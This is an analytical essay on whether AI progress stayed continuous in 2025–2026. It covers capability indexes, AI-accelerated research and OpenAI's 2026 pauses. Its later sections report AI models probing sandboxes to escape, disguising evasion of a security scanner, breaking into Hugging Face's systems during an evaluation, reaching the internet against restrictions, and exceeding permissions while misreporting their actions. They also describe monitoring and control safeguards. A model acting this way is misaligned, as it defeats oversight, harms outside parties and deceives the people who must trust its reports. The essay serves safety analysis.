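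Filan's main worry was that people would run out of calendar time even if progress stayed smooth relative to inputs. DeepMind's evidence doesn't address this, because the assumption isn't about calendar time. Mowshowitz made a related point about research. DeepMind partly justifies its focus on near-term methods by arguing that future risks won't catch it by surprise. But if a problem takes five years to solve and becomes visible two years before it turns dangerous, a developer that starts work only when the problem is visible will solve it three years after it turns dangerous. DeepMind does say that slower research is worth funding, though not as its main approach.

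Filan also pointed out that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests only if it knows which requests are dangerous. An AI might discover a new kind of weapon or attack, and its users might misuse the discovery before the developer understood the threat. Albanie agreed that DeepMind has to keep looking for new risks. The two also agreed that developers have an advantage, since they can use their best model to search for such dangers before anyone else has it. This helps only if developers search before release, and they can't learn what to look for from an ordinary test score.

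### Smooth abilities and abrupt behaviour

Mowshowitz's most fundamental objection was that a model's behaviour may change abruptly while its abilities grow smoothly. A strategy that would fail for a weak model may work for a slightly stronger one, which then has a reason to use it. He thought Shah and colleagues recognised this but gave it too little weight.

DeepMind's evidence hardly bears on this objection. Gadre and colleagues measured how often models answered questions correctly, and Ruan and colleagues measured what the models' scores had in common. Neither study tested whether the models would deceive their developers if they could get away with it, and two models with the same score could differ completely in this respect. Rohin Shah himself has said that a model's inclinations can change a lot from one version to the next. The objection could therefore be right even if approximate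 continuity holds, so DeepMind has to answer it with other parts of its plan.

One of those parts is the hope that each aligned model will help align the next, and a smooth curve of test scores is consistent with both pessimism and optimism about this. A pessimist expects each generation to be slightly less well aligned than the one that trained it. If each preserved 95% of what mattered, about 60% would be left after ten generations. An optimist can reply that a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave, so the errors could shrink instead.

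To find out who is right, developers would have to track models' behaviour as closely as their abilities, for instance by recording how often successive models mislead their testers. These records would be most useful while models are still clumsy at deception, because tests can't easily distinguish an honest model from a skilful deceiver.

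## Whether AI capabilities rose smoothly in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind based its assumption of approximate continuity on models built before April 2025, so models built since then can be used to test it. Its plan can still work if gains are sudden, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. The best data are on generality, because the research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score for overall ability.

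### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI tests quickly become too easy. Once every leading model scores 98%, a test can't show which is better, and researchers who switch to a harder one can't compare the new scores with the old. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by estimating the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulty together, on one scale. They used the scores of models that had taken both an old test and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one was. This gives researchers a way to check the assumption that progress is continuous. Two of the paper's five authors, Rohin Shah and Samuel Albanie of DeepMind, were among the people behind that assumption.

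Methods like this usually assume that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points below the test's difficulty scores 12%, one at the same level scores 50%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%.

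Epoch AI requires at least four test results for each model in its index. According to Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI, the index now draws on more than fifty tests. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Ho and colleagues assumed nothing about how capability grows with time or training computation, so the method doesn't force the scores onto a straight line. They also found that the method could detect rapid accelerations.

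The index can still hide some jumps. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten equally difficult tests, and its successor scores 88% on one of them and 50% on the rest. With a at 0.2, the best fit raises the successor's index score by less than one point, even though it gained 10 points in one skill. A jump in every skill would be much harder to miss, unless the models already scored near 100% on even the hardest tests. A model 25 points above the hardest test scores 99.3% on it and one 30 points above scores 99.8%, and a few errors in the answer key could cancel out that difference.

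Aigazine reports that Epoch now uses each model's best result across different settings. This is a fairer measure of what a model can do. But if someone finds a much better way to run a model months after its release, the index will record the gain at the release date, and the chart will not show that users suddenly gained an ability later.

### General ability since 2024

Growth in the index sped up once, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI later analysed the period starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. It found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering.

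DeepMind published its plan a year after the speed-up, so progress since then is the better test of its assumption. That progress has been steady, which favours continuity. New models kept setting records, but none raised general ability far above the trend line.

The line is smooth only on average. OpenAI's o1 scored six points more than o1-mini, which came out three months earlier, while the trend implied a gain of less than four points over that time. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record more than three months later, by only two points. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini alone is five points wide, so these deviations from the trend may be measurement error.

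Two records in late 2026 are harder to interpret. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that Astra raised the record from 163 to 169 in September. By November, according to Globaia, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. At 14 points a year, that 11-point rise would take more than nine months. But Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, so comparing figures from different months is unreliable. Globaia leaves open whether Fable 5.2's gain was a single step or the beginning of faster growth, and two records are too few to tell.

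Other indexes don't always match Epoch's. Artificial Analysis, another company that compares models, publishes an Intelligence Index. SentiSense notes that Astra at its launch only equalled its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that index and scored about five points below Anthropic's best model. Whether Astra was an advance in general ability therefore depended on which tests went into the average.

### Gains on single tests

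Single abilities rose much less evenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recorded these top scores in its standard set-up:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | ln(score / shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
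| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

In percentage points the rise looks sudden, from near zero to almost two thirds in under six months. The last column removes the effect of the S-shaped curve (the shortfall is the distance from a perfect score). On that scale the record rose by about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month after that, so the three results lie close to a straight line. Three points are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have drawn the line in March. At that point, a developer whose model scored half a percent had almost no way of knowing whether the test would stay difficult for six months or six years.

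DeepMind's limit on size applies to the change from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard set-up, so OpenAI gained 55 points in one generation. That is less than the jump from chance to more than 90% that Shah and colleagues consider worrying, but Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the new model "a meaningful step change" in a comment OpenAI published at the launch. The result favours the critics, but only for one narrow kind of puzzle. Outsiders also don't know how much more OpenAI spent on Astra than on Sol, so they can't tell whether the gain was out of proportion to the spending.

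The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures a more dangerous skill with a simulated network attack of 32 steps. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a later model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. These results don't establish that capability jumped, because the first is an average number of steps and the second is a completion rate.

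Suppose all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first mistake. A model that gets each step right 95.3% of the time will complete 16 steps on average and finish about one attempt in five. To finish three in ten, it needs to get each step right 96.3% of the time. But a model that stayed at 95.3% would still finish three or more of its ten attempts about 38% of the time.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model that gets stuck at the same obstacle every time could average 16 steps without ever finishing. The published averages therefore don't show whether the underlying skill jumped. The later model's usefulness to an attacker did rise abruptly, because an attack achieves little until it is complete and gives the attacker control. Mowshowitz had warned about this kind of threshold, while DeepMind had expected thresholds to matter little.

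### The same model in two set-ups

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize also tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with a second set-up, called the Provider Adapter, and it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The test with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard set-up.

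The software mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard set-up at maximum effort. TNW also admitted that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. That comparison makes a 55-point gain look like a 92-point gain.

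OpenAI had found something similar in July. The company was puzzled that Sol had helped solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at these games, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI turned on the same two features, Sol's score tripled. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

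If the tripling started from the 7.8% that TNW reports, Sol could score about 23% in the better set-up, and that is the fair score to compare with Astra's 99.9%. Models would then have gone from mostly failing to almost never failing in one generation, which breaks the limit on size more clearly than the standard scores do. This comparison is rough, however, because OpenAI and ARC Prize didn't use identical software.

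These results don't refute approximate continuity, since both set-ups used the same model and OpenAI had spent nearly the same on it in each. But they show that a developer that checked a dangerous ability with the standard set-up, and stopped 20 points short of its danger level to be safe, could have been 17 points past that level with the settings changed. Shah and colleagues had worried that outsiders might discover such methods. In this case OpenAI found them first, and only because the low scores on a well-known public test looked wrong.

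### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Globaia's copy of the data, the horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and has doubled every 129 days since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is close to a straight line.

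The line agrees with Epoch's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, that implies about 2.8 doublings a year, the same rate as one doubling every 129 days. But this is weaker confirmation than two independent instruments would give, because the two measures draw on many of the same models and the rule of thumb was derived using METR's results.

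METR's horizon also can't test continuity for the newest models, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Testers need tasks that the model fails in order to locate its horizon. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, a horizon of 20 hours looks much like one of 60, so a jump in the second half of 2026 would not have shown up on this chart. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

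Naam thinks the charts mislead for a different reason. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI completed real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. From these, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected.

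Naam himself explains part of the gap. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three to four times. Researchers may also give their AI harder work as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and broken tools.

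His data count against the expectation that models would become fully capable researchers in one step during 2026. They also pose a problem for DeepMind's plan, which depends on predictable progress, because test scores rose smoothly but were a poor guide to what models could do at work. If one weakness, such as difficulty with unclear instructions, explains most of the gap between test scores and performance at work, fixing it could suddenly let models do much more, as longer range did for aeroplanes.

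### The missing inputs

DeepMind's assumption is about ability relative to inputs such as training computation, but nearly all these measurements plot ability against time. Developers have not published how much computation they used to train their closed 2026 models, so the same index scores can support opposite conclusions about whether the assumption held.

The 2024 speed-up, from 8 to 15 index points a year, is an example. Globaia estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gain from each tenfold increase in computation rose from 11.4 points to 21.5. But if the leading developers had raised their computation twentyfold a year after 2024, the gain would have been 11.5 points per tenfold increase, about the same as before.

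A single doubling of the gain per unit of input would not be the drastic acceleration that DeepMind counts as a jump, but doublings every year or two would soon add up to one.

Companies with more revenue can buy more computation, so revenue growth gives a rough idea of how fast the inputs to AI grew. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. If they are right, critics who point to faster progress in 2026 are describing progress over calendar time, which doesn't contradict DeepMind's assumption that progress is continuous relative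 to inputs.

Outsiders can check little about what caused the gains in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's scores, treats the gains as a jump of that size. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved and could confidently attribute the gains to human research, not AI assistance, but it kept the details secret. The essay considers a larger training run another likely cause. Eight months of progress from a research insight that took little extra effort would count against DeepMind's assumption of continuous progress, but the same gains from a much bigger training run would not.

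### Research done by AI

Research effort is the hardest input to measure, and in 2026 AI began to supply a noticeable part of it. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each Claude did. Claude led a task if it did most of the work and a person approved the result. The share it led rose from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. No kind of task was fully automated.

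Those figures rose unevenly, but they count tasks that pass a cut-off, so many tasks improving slightly in the same month can produce a large jump. Claude also rated the tasks, and its ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time.

The index measures who did the work, but not how much faster it went. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had set a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the confidential version of its risk report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section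 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, its models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since.

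The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's models may have improved faster than the industry's as a whole because the company was catching up with its rivals.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, develops this into an alternative explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Both could be the effect of training models to reason on a large scale, which reached Anthropic a year later. The industry would then have had one surprise and not two, which matters for DeepMind's limit on frequency.

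Anthropic's models have since taken the lead, so the catch-up explanation can be tested against the simple one. If Anthropic was improving faster because it was catching up, its pace would tend to slow once it was ahead. The record score was 174 in November 2026. It should reach about 188 by November 2027 if the industry's old trend holds, or about 203 if Anthropic keeps up its recent pace and its version of the index is comparable to Epoch's.

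The other alternative to a steady acceleration is a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

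METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. DeepMind's definition counts AI assistance as an input, so a doubling of pace is consistent with continuity if it came from more research. Whether the acceleration was continuous therefore depends on how much research AI added, and estimates of that differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* had put the speed-up at 1.6 times in engineering and 1.15 to 1.2 times in AI progress overall.

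If research effort grew twelvefold and the pace of progress doubled, each unit of effort achieved far less than before, and there was no jump of any kind. If effort grew only 1.6-fold, the pace increased by more than effort did. Neither figure is a good measure of effort, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and engineering is only part of research. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Counting AI systems doesn't help much either, because about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August and nobody knows how many researchers that is worth.

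The acceleration is a clearer problem for predictability, because the people who follow these trends most closely did not expect it. Mowshowitz notes that it surprised METR's own team. Three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that generally expects fast AI progress, had put the chance of such a pace below 4%. DeepMind can answer that these forecasts were about calendar time, but a developer has to prepare its safeguards in calendar time.

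DeepMind's answer to fast progress is to have AI do safety research too, but the first figures on this are not encouraging. Anthropic used 6% of its research computation for safety in one week in July. For the computation its AI systems used when doing research themselves, the share was 12%. The true shares are higher, because the company counted work that helps both safety and capability as capability work, and one week can't show a trend.

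If AI's contribution to progress was a one-time acceleration and the pace now holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, 2027 will bring four to five years' worth, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Globaia reports that METR's findings fit both possibilities. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

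Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that developers have the most reason to keep secret the data needed to test DeepMind's assumption.

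## How developers released and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI argued in March 2025 that releasing AI systems helps make them safe. In 2026 it repeatedly paused work on its models or restricted access to them, mostly because of problems that arose before public release.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Stage | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | A long-running model got around its restrictions | Limited use by staff | Paused access, added safeguards, restored limited access |
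| July | AI agents broke into another company's systems | Cybersecurity evaluation | Stopped some research runs and later paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability | Evaluation before release | Paused internal work that lacked stronger security, then restricted access at release |
| 20 September | An agent that was meant to stay offline reached a public chatbot | Training | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
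| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Internal tests | Shelved the release planned for October |

### A model that kept trying

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

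In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in), found one, and published the results. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the post, other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cited it.

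In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told the user that it was getting around the scanner.

Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction. A model that keeps trying can be much more likely to get past one, even if it is no better at any single attempt. If each attempt to get out of a sandbox has a 0.5% chance of success, a model that stops after 20 attempts gets out about 10% of the time, and one that makes 500 attempts gets out about 92% of the time. Mowshowitz had warned about this kind of change in 2025, when he argued that behaviour could shift abruptly while abilities grew smoothly.

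OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that tracks the model's actions across a whole task, because a series of individually acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

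OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does support the claim that developers can't find every problem in advance, since ordinary work exposed failures that the tests had missed. But the 2025 statement presented iterative deployment as a way to give society time to adapt and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. In this case only OpenAI's staff used the model, and they found the failures without a public release. The episode therefore supports trying a model on real work before trusting it, but not letting the public try it first.

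Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour, but thought it had treated only a symptom. He found it hard to believe that the model had merely forgotten that it wasn't supposed to leave its sandbox. He thought the model put finishing the task above its instructions, and that the safeguards mostly caught its attempts without removing the motive. He wrote that iteration can work if a developer uses it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer that keeps patching each new case is sitting on a "time bomb".

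OpenAI reported what its safeguards caught, but not how often the model attempted something forbidden before and after the extra training. Its results therefore don't show whether the model itself improved or only the monitoring did. Fewer attempts would suggest that the model had improved.

The episode does fit one gradualist prediction, that clumsy misbehaviour will appear before skilful misbehaviour, because the model announced its evasions. Mowshowitz agreed that improving models a little at a time produces early warnings with little harm, but he thought developers had been "absurdly lucky" that models produced them so readily. He also pointed out that people hear about an escape when the model uses it to report finished work, and might never hear about other kinds.

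He suggested that the right response might be to treat the training run as a failure and start again, since otherwise a developer risks teaching the model to hide its misalignment. He acknowledged that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted "neither alarmism nor complacency" and trusted measurement, monitoring and openness. The two positions are compatible until a model becomes good at hiding what it does, because measurement and monitoring would then start to fail.

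### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had presented testing in "secure, controlled settings" as a precaution for models too risky to release, but this test harmed an outside company.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on tests it ran after the break-in, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped it. If so, customers were using OpenAI's models under stricter controls than its own researchers were.

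OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps explain the gap. The company had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on major runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI had misjudged which work was riskiest, and watching releases closely would not have corrected that mistake.

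Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the handoff. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they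 can't. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored models.

Sam Altman said the August pause kept OpenAI's commitment to step in when capabilities began to outpace its ability to ensure safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI's 2025 statement had not named a finding that would make the company stop, so the pause was stronger evidence of its willingness to stop than the statement was. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that the best time to act was before risks fully materialised, but much of the new protection came after agents had attacked a real company.

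The break-in is hard to classify as a success or a failure for learning by trial and error. OpenAI survived the error, published what it had learned, and changed its practice at some expense, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. In 2025, Hamza Chaudhry complained of "reckless experimenting on the public". He was referring to products released too early, but his complaint applies at least as well to an evaluation that reaches another company's systems.

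### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Without waiting for a final rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

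On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's final rating as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, but judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's standard for release and still cause serious trouble for a company, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms.

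OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI would then extend access to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considered riskier would get a version that refused more kinds of requests.

This resembles the staged release of GPT-2. In both cases, OpenAI worried about misuse, released the model in steps, and wanted to give defenders time to prepare. The defenders were researchers building detectors of machine-written text in 2019 and people finding and fixing software flaws in 2026.

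OpenAI restricted GPT-2 and Astra in very different ways, though. The small GPT-2 could not write as well as the full model whatever its users did. The public version of Astra has the restricted abilities, and only OpenAI's safeguards keep people from using them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. In practice, OpenAI also screens requests with separate software and can investigate or restrict suspicious accounts. It had no such controls over GPT-2 once people had downloaded the files.

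The comparison with 2019 does not hold for a model that can act without being asked. GPT-2 could only produce text, so OpenAI controlled the risk by deciding who got which version. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard both against people using the model for attacks and against the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Choosing customers carefully does little to prevent unauthorised actions, which are already a danger during training.

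### Another escape, and a model held back

OpenAI reported that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". The company had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In the test, a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

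That is a large improvement, and it answers part of Mowshowitz's criticism, because this time OpenAI measured how often the models tried to misbehave. But OpenAI built the test from a known failure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The two tests set up different temptations, and the results suggest that a model that behaves well in a copy of the last incident can still misbehave in a situation its developer has not thought of.

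The new controls faced a real failure on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, which met the target OpenAI had set in August, and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That response looks slow, since staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm for the most serious alerts, but OpenAI may have ranked this one lower. The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

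The breach came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security requirements. In August, the company had said that a single breach of its new network controls should not be enough for a model to reach the internet. This was the third time in a few months that one of its models had got out of an environment meant to contain it, though people found out more quickly than before.

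A few days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

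Jain described a trade-off. According to Mint, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. The persistence that made the July model useful had also led it to keep looking for a way out. A developer that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks may keep running into this problem, because the model will often treat a restriction as another obstacle to finishing.

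GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the best evidence so far on whether safety lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI had just released what it considered its best-behaved model and published the methods it thought had made the difference. Astra, its successor and a modest update judging by the name, was worse in some of the respects that mattered most. Rohin Shah had told Wiblin that a model's inclinations can change a lot from one version to the next, and that apparently happened here. The lessons still helped with testing, since OpenAI knew what to look for and caught the problem before release.

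In 2025, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of excessive caution. Eighteen months later, it was again withholding a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November it was still citing Astra as a model it had held back. This time the reason was the model's own conduct rather than what users might do with it. The decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dismissal of its earlier caution over GPT-2, but it fits Brundage's view that releasing models step by step sometimes requires a developer to wait.

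### Safety cases and the burden of proof

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries.

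Brundage had worried that OpenAI's 2025 statement put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. A safety case puts it on the developer, who must justify going ahead. The rule also applies during training, which may be months before release. If OpenAI follows it, the company will have accepted much of what Brundage and the MIRI author asked for.

OpenAI's commitment is still loose, since it treats full safety cases as an aspiration and described its guidelines as initial. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so people within OpenAI's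 own structure still judge whether the argument for proceeding is good enough.

OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Even without a jump in capabilities, this complexity means that a more capable model can present problems its predecessor did not have, which limits what developers can learn from studying the predecessor. In 2025 OpenAI had mentioned those limits only as a qualification. By September 2026 it treated them as a reason to require a new argument before training continued.

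### What OpenAI said about progress afterwards

OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew its claim of continuous progress in its July, August and early September posts on these events, but it described the pace differently. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that models had grown more useful "steadily" and counted this as an advantage for safety. In August 2026 it wrote that capabilities were "rapidly accelerating" and that its ability to understand, align and secure them had to stay ahead. Both descriptions can be true if the inputs accelerated too, but a developer has less time to learn from each model when capabilities accelerate.

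OpenAI's proposals for restraint also changed. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. In November 2025, OpenAI said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without robust ways to align and control them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. A year later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said society could relax the limits as safety methods improved and people's own capabilities grew. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

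They suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is *e*^L, where L is the model's average loss for each piece of text it predicts. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely continuations. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7.

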